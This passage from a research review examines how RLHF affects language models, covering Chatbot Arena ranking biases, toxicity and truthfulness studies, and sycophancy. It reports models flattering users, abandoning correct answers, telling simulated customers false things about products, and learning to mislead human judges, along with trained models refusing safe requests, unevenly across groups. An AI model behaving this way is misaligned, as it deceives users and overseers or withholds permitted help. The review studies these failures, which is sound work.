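Chatbot Arena uses human visitors as judges instead of GPT-4. Each visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. In 2024 its operators added answer length and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking, and found that style affected these votes too. Length had the largest effect. Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

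Style control does not correct for selective reporting of results. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, reported that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Choosing the best score among several versions of a model inflates its ranking even when the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten identical models and each score has a random error of about 10 Elo points, the highest score will overstate the model's strength by about 15 points on average. That is close to the 18-point lead over ChatGPT that Meta's human raters gave Llama 2-Chat. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and showed that training on such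 data improves performance on prompts like the site's.

Even an accurate ranking cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, and neither can Meta's and OpenAI's product comparisons. Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena on 20 November 2024 had public post-training data.

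## A Harvard test that found no toxicity gain and lower truthfulness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four small public models before and after each stage of training. They found that RLHF left toxicity roughly unchanged and lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about a quarter. Most of that loss came from SFT, in which the models imitated replies from Anthropic's preference data. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of training on those replies than about the effects of PPO or DPO.

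### Design and results

The Harvard team started from four base models, Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with 7 billion. They trained them on about 100,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dataset, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. They first used SFT to train each model to imitate the chosen replies, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting model. They ran each test five times.

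This SFT stage was unusual because it trained on the chosen replies in HH, which are only the ones that crowdworkers preferred to the alternative. OpenAI used example answers that its contractors had written to be good. Anthropic didn't fine-tune on its chosen replies in its main experiments, which used context distillation instead of SFT.

An earlier version of the paper, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), covered Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and reached different conclusions on several measures. The table compares the two versions. Changes listed for the published version are averages over the four models and both algorithms, except where the table gives PPO and DPO separately.

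| Measure | Published result | Stage mainly responsible | 2024 version, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | No change beyond the margin of error | SFT raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it | Rose with PPO, fell with DPO |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | Down 25% | SFT | Fell with both |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150%, from under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT | Rose with both |
| Private information revealed | Up 12% | PPO and DPO | Little change at 6.9 billion |
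| Ethical violations missed | Down from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) and 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then further gains from PPO and DPO | Fell with PPO, rose with DPO |

Only the truthfulness and stereotype results go in the same direction for both algorithms in both versions. The researchers changed the models, the scoring and some settings between versions, so it is hard to say why the other results changed.

### Toxicity

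To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue about 1,200 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that readily draw out toxic text, and about 1,200 that were not toxic. Each model wrote five continuations per opening. Perspective API scored all five, and the researchers kept the highest score. The average of these scores is the expected maximum toxicity:

$$\text{EMT}(M) = E_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le 5} \text{Toxicity}\big(M(x)^{(j)}\big)\Big]$$

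Here *D* is the set of openings and *M(x)^(j)* is model *M*'s *j*-th continuation of opening *x*. A model that scores 0.1 on four continuations and 0.9 on the fifth gets 0.9 for that opening, although its average is 0.26. The measure also rises with the number of continuations, so these results are not comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues, who drew 25 per opening.

To explain the flat toxicity result, Li and colleagues scored the training data for toxicity. The chosen replies averaged 0.13, with 5.7% above 0.5, while the rejected replies averaged 0.18, with 8.6% above 0.5. SFT uses only the chosen replies, so it teaches the model to imitate some toxic text. PPO and DPO also use the rejected replies, which are usually more toxic, so they move the model back toward less toxic text.

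The second half of this explanation is plausible, but the signal must be weak. At most 14.3% of pairs contained a highly toxic reply, and that assumes no pair contained two. The model therefore learned nothing about avoiding highly toxic text from at least six out of seven pairs.

The first half fits the non-toxic openings better than the toxic ones. In the 2024 version, the 6.9-billion-parameter base model's continuations averaged 0.087 on non-toxic openings, below the 0.13 of the chosen replies, so imitating those replies could well have made the model more toxic. On toxic openings the base model averaged 0.413, and imitating much milder text would not obviously raise that.

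InstructGPT had also shown no toxicity gain without a request for respectful language. Li and colleagues did make such a request, telling the models that they had to "align with human morals", and still found no gain. The instruction may have had little effect on their models, in which case it could not have revealed much of a gain. In the 2024 version, the 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model scored 0.597 with that instruction and 0.611 when told to be toxic and rude. By contrast, InstructGPT's average score at a similar size more than doubled when the prompt asked for offensive text.

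### How large was the loss of truthfulness?

The 25% fall is almost certainly relative, meaning a score of 40% would become 30%. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 31% on the ethics test, which is the average of the relative changes (33% for PPO and 29% for DPO), not of the differences in percentage points (18.5 and 16.5). The 150% rise in agreement with stereotypes must also be relative, because that scale ends at 100%.

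The 2024 version gives accuracies for each model. These are the percentages of TruthfulQA's 817 questions that the two largest answered correctly.

| Parameters | Base | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 36.8 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| 6.9 billion | 37.9 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 30.5 |

At 6.9 billion parameters, SFT accounts for 12.3 of the 13.7 points that separate the base model from the PPO model.

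Guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, so the larger PPO model was about as accurate as chance. The smaller one scored far below chance, which is strange for a multiple-choice test. Even a model that had learned popular misconceptions would have to choose them very consistently to score as low as 10%.

Another explanation is that the model often failed to give an answer that counted. The test showed the options and asked the model to repeat the correct one. In the 2024 version, the smallest models scored exactly zero after SFT. For the published version, Li and colleagues dropped models below 1.4 billion parameters because those models did not reliably follow the answer formats. Among the remaining base models, 92% to 100% of answers repeated one of the options. Li and colleagues did not report the same figures for the trained models, where the problem would matter most.

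The scoring can be awkward. In the paper's own example, the question was whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, and the model wrote the number of the correct option followed by the words of a wrong one. The other three options all said that the living outnumber the dead, which is the flaw in TruthfulQA that Turner later described.

Some of the drop in truthfulness may therefore have occurred because the models became worse at taking this test. Anthropic and DeepMind avoided the problem by using a version that requires no writing. Testing the Harvard models on that version would show how much of the 25% drop remains.

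### Stereotypes, ethics and privacy

To measure stereotyping, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 biased statements, combining 24 demographic groups with 16 topics and three wordings. The score is the share of answers that agreed. The researchers suggested that training for helpfulness made the models more likely to agree with users, a form of sycophancy.

The ethics test has a related weakness. It describes 983 actions and asks whether each is morally wrong, and the correct answer is always yes. A model that had become more likely to say yes to any question would look more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second. The published results fit this pattern. Agreement more than doubled on the first test, and the share of violations recognised on the second rose from 43% to about 60%. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would distinguish moral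 judgement from a habit of agreeing.

A tendency to say yes cannot explain all the results, though. In the 2024 version, DPO made the 6.9-billion-parameter model agree with more stereotypes, but it also raised the share of violations the model missed from 38% to 54%.

In the privacy test, the models were given personal details, such as several people's phone numbers, with a warning to keep them private, and were then asked for one of them. A model must be able to find and copy the number to reveal it, and larger models revealed it far more often. In the 2024 version, the 6.9-billion-parameter base model already revealed 92% of the details, which left little room for training to make it worse. In the published results, PPO and DPO affected privacy more than SFT did. Li and colleagues thought that comparisons favouring helpful replies had made the models more compliant without teaching them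 why privacy matters.

### What the chosen replies contain

An audit of the HH dataset supports the view that its chosen replies are poor examples to imitate. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, researchers at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal labelled about 4,200 replies that crowdworkers had preferred in the harmlessness data. They rated only 11.8% as acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them because the alternative was worse.

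The researchers labelled the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so the exact shares depend on their judgement. But the distinction matters for SFT, which discards the rejected reply and treats the other as an example to follow, even when it is only the less bad of the two. A comparison between two bad replies is still useful for training methods that use both.

Perspective misses much of this harm because a reply can be harmful without being rude, as with polite instructions for stealing something. The harmlessness data make up about 27% of HH, so a 43.7% rate of harmful replies there implies that roughly 12% of all chosen replies are harmful, about twice the share that Perspective scored as highly toxic.

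The auditors also trained three small models on HH with SFT and DPO, then tested how often they refused safe and unsafe requests.

| Base model | Unsafe refused, helpfulness data only (%) | Unsafe refused, all HH data (%) | Safe refused, all HH data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0 | 61 | 34 |
| Pythia 2.8 billion | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| OPT 2.7 billion | 1 | 63 | 26 |

The harmlessness data clearly changed the models' behaviour, but some of the replies counted as refusals said only that the model was sorry but did not understand the question. The models had learned to write this too, and the program that counted refusals searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on all the data and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. A model that often replies this way would do badly on a test that requires it to repeat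 one of several options, which is another reason to suspect that the test's format accounts for part of the Harvard result.

Refusals also varied by group. When the auditors asked similar safe questions about different groups, GPT-2 refused 92% of those about African Americans and 30% of those about young people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, so a model can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of harm. Removing training conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe requests from 34% to 23%, but did not help Pythia.

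Li and colleagues tried to trace the changes in their models to particular training examples. Their method estimates how the model's loss on its test answers would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. Retraining the model without each example would take too much computation, so the method uses the slopes of the loss and an approximation of its curvature instead. One pair they flagged as likely to do harm contained replies to a question about whether blonde people are really dumb, and one reply said that some stereotypes are well founded. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a small number of examples seemed to drive most of SFT's effect on truthfulness. If so, removing them might prevent much of the drop in truthfulness, and retraining without them would test the estimate.

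### Why the large laboratories found gains

The reward model is an unlikely cause, mainly because most of the damage came from SFT, which does not use one. Li and colleagues also used a public reward model, with 6 billion parameters, that picked the preferred reply 69% of the time. That is about as accurate as the best reward model in the public reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, and more accurate than Meta's helpfulness model was on Meta's own test set.

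Model size explains more of the drop in truthfulness. Anthropic found truthfulness gains only in its larger models, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3, so a loss at 1.4 billion parameters is not surprising. But Meta reported a large gain for Llama 2-Chat at 7 billion parameters, the size of the largest Harvard model.

Differences in training data best explain the disagreement. SFT on human-written examples made Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model more truthful, and DPO on the HH comparisons did the same for Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, which had already gone through SFT on other data. So neither SFT at this size nor the HH comparisons have to lower truthfulness. The Harvard experiment differs in using HH's chosen replies as examples to imitate. The comparison is not exact, because the Wang and Ivison studies scored free answers instead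 of multiple choice. Repeating the Harvard experiment while changing only the SFT data would test this explanation.

Li and colleagues expected larger models to show similar trends, because earlier research suggested that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy on the measures that got worse. That is weak support for the prediction, since two models can be equally untruthful before training and still respond to it differently. For truthfulness, the existing evidence also contradicts the prediction. Anthropic's gain grew with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model gained 12 points from DPO. The prediction is better supported for bias, which also rose in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Sparrow.

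Their own results cannot isolate the effect of model size either, because they trained the larger models with lower learning rates, which make each update smaller. The rate at 6.9 billion parameters was 50 times lower than at 1.4 billion for SFT and 200 times lower for PPO. A smaller effect in a larger model could therefore come from its size or from the lower learning rate.

### Later tests on newer models

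Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, came close to repeating the design. They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion on the HH comparisons, mostly with DPO, but measured only racial bias. Their test gives the model a tweet in African American English or the same tweet in Standard American English and asks it to describe the speaker. For each trait *t*, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", they calculated

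$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(t \mid x_i)}{P(t \mid y_i)}$$

where *x_i* and *y_i* are the two versions of tweet *i*, *n* is the number of tweets, and *P* is the probability the model gives to the trait. A score above zero means that the model links the trait more strongly with African American English.

DPO raised Llama 3's scores by an average of 0.175, which makes a typical trait about 19% more likely after African American English, relative to the standard version. When the researchers ran SFT first, on 100,000 examples from a different dataset, the average change was only 0.053, or about 5%. Overall, Llama 3 linked very good and very bad traits with African American English and neutral ones with the standard dialect. Neither DPO nor two other preference methods changed this pattern much, even when the researchers trained for three passes instead of one or used other preference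 data.

The Harvard models' large shift towards stereotypes therefore did not appear on this measure. The two results are compatible, because a model can become more likely to agree with a prejudiced statement without forming new associations. Barnhart and colleagues also found that openly stated bias was easier to change than bias triggered by dialect.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested truthfulness and confidence by asking the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects, at each stage of its training. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The last column below shows the share of confident answers that were wrong.

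| Stage | Confident and right (%) | Confident and wrong (%) | Confident answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4 |
| SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8 |
| DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 12 |
| Final | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13 |

Most of the new confident answers were correct, but confidence predicted accuracy less well at every stage. OpenAI had seen the same loss of calibration in GPT-4. Tülu 3's score on TruthfulQA rose during the DPO stage, so a model can get better at rejecting popular myths while making more confident mistakes about obscure facts.

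These figures need some caution because results elsewhere in the paper contradict each other. One set shows Mistral's accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, while another shows it rising on both of the question sets that make up the total. The study therefore does not settle whether post-training made the models less accurate overall.

Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three 32-billion-parameter models from the same family. The model trained only with SFT scored 20.8% on truthfulness, the one trained only with reinforcement learning scored 36.2%, and the one trained with both scored 33.5%. This fits the Harvard finding that SFT did most of the harm, but the models were trained separately, and differences in their data could produce the same gap.

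## Sycophancy: whether human approval costs truthfulness

Li and colleagues suspected that training for helpfulness had made their models more likely to agree with users, even about stereotypes. If so, RLHF's gains in preference and truthfulness can conflict, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Studies of preference data and reward models confirm this preference. But RLHF may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Some base models already tend to agree with users, and in three recent open models most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training began.

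### How approval can reward a false answer

A judge may share the user's mistake, or may choose the better-written answer because they don't know the subject. Either way, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. Over many comparisons, it learns to reward both accuracy and agreement with the user. When the user is wrong, these conflict, and the score depends on which one the model weights more heavily.

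A reward model can increase sycophancy even if it gives correct answers higher scores on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that this happens when sycophantic answers make up a disproportionate share of the starting model's highest-scoring answers. Because the best policy under the KL-penalised objective reweights the starting model's answers by exp(*r*/*β*), the share of sycophantic answers rises if

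$$E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{sycophantic}\big] > E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{not sycophantic}\big]$$

Here *π₀* is the starting model, *r* is the reward, *β* is the strength of the KL penalty, and each average is over the starting model's answers of that kind.

Suppose every correct answer scores 1, while half the sycophantic answers score 2 and half score −1, so that sycophantic answers average only 0.5. With a *β* of 1, the left side is 3.88 and the right side is 2.72, so sycophancy increases. With a *β* of 10, which keeps the model much closer to its starting point, the two sides are 1.06 and 1.11, so sycophancy falls. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on how hard a laboratory optimises against it.

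### Five assistants and the preferences behind them

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the largest Llama 2-Chat. They found sycophancy in all five on four kinds of task:

- **Feedback.** Users asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a mathematics problem. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
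- **Challenges.** Users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Suggested answers.** Users suggested an answer but said they were unsure of it. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, in Llama 2-Chat. GPT-4 was the least affected.
- **Users' mistakes.** Users asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

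Assistants from three companies were all sycophantic. But the researchers did not compare them with their base or SFT versions, so the tests cannot show that RLHF caused the sycophancy.

To look for a cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected crowdworkers' choices. Together the features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply crowdworkers chose, though they also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about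 six percentage points.

Agreeing with a user is not a fault if the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which re-examined HH and two other preference datasets at Meta. In HH, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena votes and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

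In HH, the gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Crowdworkers therefore favored agreement most strongly where it was usually deserved. Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, with gaps of 14.2 and 23.4 points. Training on votes from the same site had also made the Allen Institute's models less safe, so the choice of judges seems to matter for both sycophancy and safety. Even deserved agreement carries some risk, because a reward model could learn from it to reward agreement in general.

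### Persuasive errors and stronger optimisation

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people and reward models rate sycophantic answers above correct ones. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared persuasive answers that endorsed it with answers that corrected it. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The five crowdworkers who judged each pair also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

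The test was demanding because the researchers had made the sycophantic answers persuasive, using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 candidates. The brief corrections gave no reasons, so the 95% figure partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. The crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. Their choices are therefore better evidence of how easily a good argument can mislead a judge than of whether people like others to agree with them. Later experiments tested directly how easily judges are misled.

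Stronger optimisation had mixed effects. Replies selected by Claude 2's reward model from up to 32 candidates deferred less to users' suggested answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model more often gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

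The reward model also removed less sycophancy than a better one could have. The researchers had a model told to be sycophantic generate 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, then selected the best. About 75% of the answers chosen by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an idealised judge that always preferred the truth. Claude 2's reward model had learned from AI judgements of harmlessness as well as human judgements of helpfulness, so these results don't reflect human approval alone.

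### A trend that OpenAI's base models did not show

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), an earlier Anthropic study, suggested that sycophancy came from somewhere other than RLHF. Perez and colleagues wrote prompts in which an invented user, such as a language researcher who thought the field was making good progress, described their background and opinions. The prompts then asked the model to agree or disagree with a related claim. They counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer that matched the user's view. This rate rose sharply with model size but hardly changed with the amount of RLHF, and large models were sycophantic even without any RLHF.

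The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, ran the language-research part of this test on OpenAI's models. The base models agreed with the user only slightly more often than the neutral rate of 50%, and larger ones were no more sycophantic. The rate was 53.7% for davinci, the largest original GPT-3 model, and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that the GPT-4 base model, which was not publicly available, scored 56.7%.

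Readers suggested several explanations for the difference, and nostalgebraist tested two of them. nostalgebraist's first analysis averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Anthropic counted how often that answer was the more likely one. Switching to Anthropic's measure gave very similar results. Adding the words "I believe the best answer is" to the prompt, as Anthropic had, moved davinci up to 56.7% and davinci-002 down to 52.6%. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's model without RLHF had gone through context distillation, but Perez's reply to the same question seems to have ruled that out. The companies' training data remain a possible cause.

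Google's results were closer to Anthropic's. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google researchers found sycophancy in PaLM base models with at least 62 billion parameters. It increased with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. Because sycophancy rose with size at two companies but not at a third, the rise cannot be treated as a general property of base models.

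Results from OpenAI's tuned models make it harder to attribute sycophancy to reinforcement learning in particular. In a quicker first run of the test, the same blogger measured agreement of 57% for the GPT-3.5 base model, 95% for text-davinci-002 and 93% for text-davinci-003. Of the three, OpenAI trained only text-davinci-003 with PPO. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people wrote or rated highly, so human approval may have made that model sycophantic without any reinforcement learning of its own.

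### Which stage of training adds sycophancy

Yao and colleagues argue that the conflicting results partly reflect the difference between deferring to a claim in the prompt, as in Perez's test, and abandoning an answer when the user objects. They used multiple-choice questions to test both behaviours in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base model to final release.

They also separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model holds its answer:

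$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}$$

Here *a* is the model's original answer, *x* is the answer the user suggests, and *p₀* and *p_s* are the model's probabilities without and with the suggestion. The first logarithm is the original answer's lead, and the suggested answer can replace it only if the push is at least as large as that lead. With a lead of 1, a push of 2 changes the answer. With a lead of 5, the same push lowers the odds in favour of the original answer from 148:1 to 20:1, but the answer stays the same.

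Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. Tuned models therefore changed their answers less often when a claim appeared in the prompt, even though they gave the claim no less weight. Counting only changed answers would make them seem more resistant to sycophancy than they are.

Every base model already shifted its answers toward claims in the prompt, and the shift depended on the speaker. For example, it was larger for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. But part of the shift was not deference, because mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", moved the models at least half as much as saying that a professor had endorsed it.

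Objections produced a different pattern. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Tülu 3 abandoned answers most often after SFT and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2, another model from the same institute, did so more often after each stage.

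In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between Tülu 3 and OLMo. They ran three tests at each stage of training. The first measured how often models dropped correct answers under pressure, the second repeated Perez's opinion test, and the third measured excessive validation and indirectness in personal advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
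|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | SmolLM3, 3 billion | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Dropping correct answers | OLMo 3, 7 billion | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Dropping correct answers | Tülu 3, 8 billion | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3, 3 billion | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Matching opinions | OLMo 3, 7 billion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Matching opinions | Tülu 3, 8 billion | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
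| Personal advice | SmolLM3, 3 billion | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3, 7 billion | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3, 8 billion | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after SFT was 11.7 points on the opinion test, and it came from OLMo 3's last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Human approval does not easily explain that increase. The base models scored about 72% on the same test, so OpenAI's near-neutral base models were not typical.

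In the first test, base models dropped correct answers more often than tuned ones, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers. But Yang's simulated users made up to four increasingly forceful objections, including arguments and citations, and the models answered in free text. Yao's finding is limited to a bare objection in a multiple-choice test.

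Yang and colleagues investigated where the models might have learned sycophancy. They found a pattern of internal activity that made replies more sycophantic when strengthened, then measured how strongly the training data activated it. SFT and preference data activated it to a broadly similar degree on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. Preferred replies activated the pattern more than rejected ones in all three model families, so the preference data still somewhat encouraged sycophancy.

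These results don't rule out a loss of truthfulness under the original PPO recipe, because all three models were trained with DPO or a related method, and stronger models had written much of the SFT data. Those stronger models had gone through preference training themselves, so human approval could have shaped the examples indirectly, as it could have in Wang and colleagues' toxicity results.

Comparisons between Llama 3.1's base and instruction-tuned versions have produced mixed results. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one piece of text to another. The ten early heads that contributed most to sycophancy in the tuned 8-billion-parameter model had, on average, more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

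By contrast, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, credit RLHF with protecting the tuned version. They trained both the base model and the tuned version to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, using about 20 examples in which the user was right. They then applied consistency training, which trains a model on its own outputs so that it behaves similarly across related prompts or samples. The rate of confirming wrong answers rose by 19.8 percentage points in the base model and fell by 0.2 points in the tuned version.

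The two versions differ by all of Meta's post-training, including SFT, so the gap cannot be attributed to RLHF alone. They may also have started with different sycophancy rates. Across the study's models, the rate before consistency training averaged 77.6% and varied widely. A tuned model that already confirmed nearly every wrong answer would have had little room to get worse. In a separate test closer to RLHF, the researchers trained four models on whichever of their own answers an outside reward model scored highest. Sycophancy did not fall in 18 of 20 runs, but the average increase was only 1.5 points.

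### Training for satisfaction

The clearest evidence that seeking approval can reduce truthfulness comes from training aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for its truth. They tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models as assistants in a simulated shop. The assistant could see product information, but the customer could see only the price. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

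| What the product information showed | Before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

After RLHF, more than 80% of the replies received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. But if the three situations were equally common, the share of replies that matched the product information would have fallen from about 71% to 44%.

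The model did not seem to have become confused about the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it about them separately in multiple-choice form and compared its answers with what it told customers:

$$BI = 1 - |r|$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement in the multiple-choice question and whether it asserts that statement to the customer. The "Bullshit Index" is 0 if the model always asserts what it rates as true, or always the opposite, and 1 if the two are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. A model can therefore do well on a multiple-choice truthfulness test and still mislead people in conversation, so the multiple-choice gains at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Allen Institute are limited evidence of truthfulness in conversation.

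The researchers designed the shop to make honesty conflict with satisfaction, so these numbers don't describe RLHF in general. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same training raised four kinds of misleading language by only about 8% to 10%. People also disagreed widely about which replies were misleading, so these smaller increases are less certain than the findings on false product claims.

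A similar conflict became public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

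OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This early assessment included no published measurements, so it does not show how much the ratings contributed. It also suggests that a reward signal can restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it.

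OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. More preference testing of the same kind would probably not have helped, because users' approval was part of the problem. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when users liked the model.

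Replacing human judges with AI ones does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an AI judge that was told to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model inappropriately agreed with users about three percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

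OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found such an effect across 14 models. Placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points, without further training.

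## The experiment on misleading human judges and its failed replication

Liang and colleagues' simulated customers rewarded false claims about products they could not inspect. A 2024 experiment tested whether ordinary RLHF has a similar effect on real people, making a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more accurate. RLHF appeared to do this in both a reading task and a programming task. But a 2025 reanalysis found that in the reading task the reward model never received the stories, and the language model received only their openings. When the reanalysis used the full stories, a newer model and different prompts, RLHF made the answers much more accurate.

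### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose tasks with answers they could check. The reading task used QuALITY, which has questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, which has coding problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests. They started from two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and applied SFT and then PPO. They compared the models before and after PPO to separate its effects from those of SFT.

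The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and a more general one trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between the judges' own verdicts.

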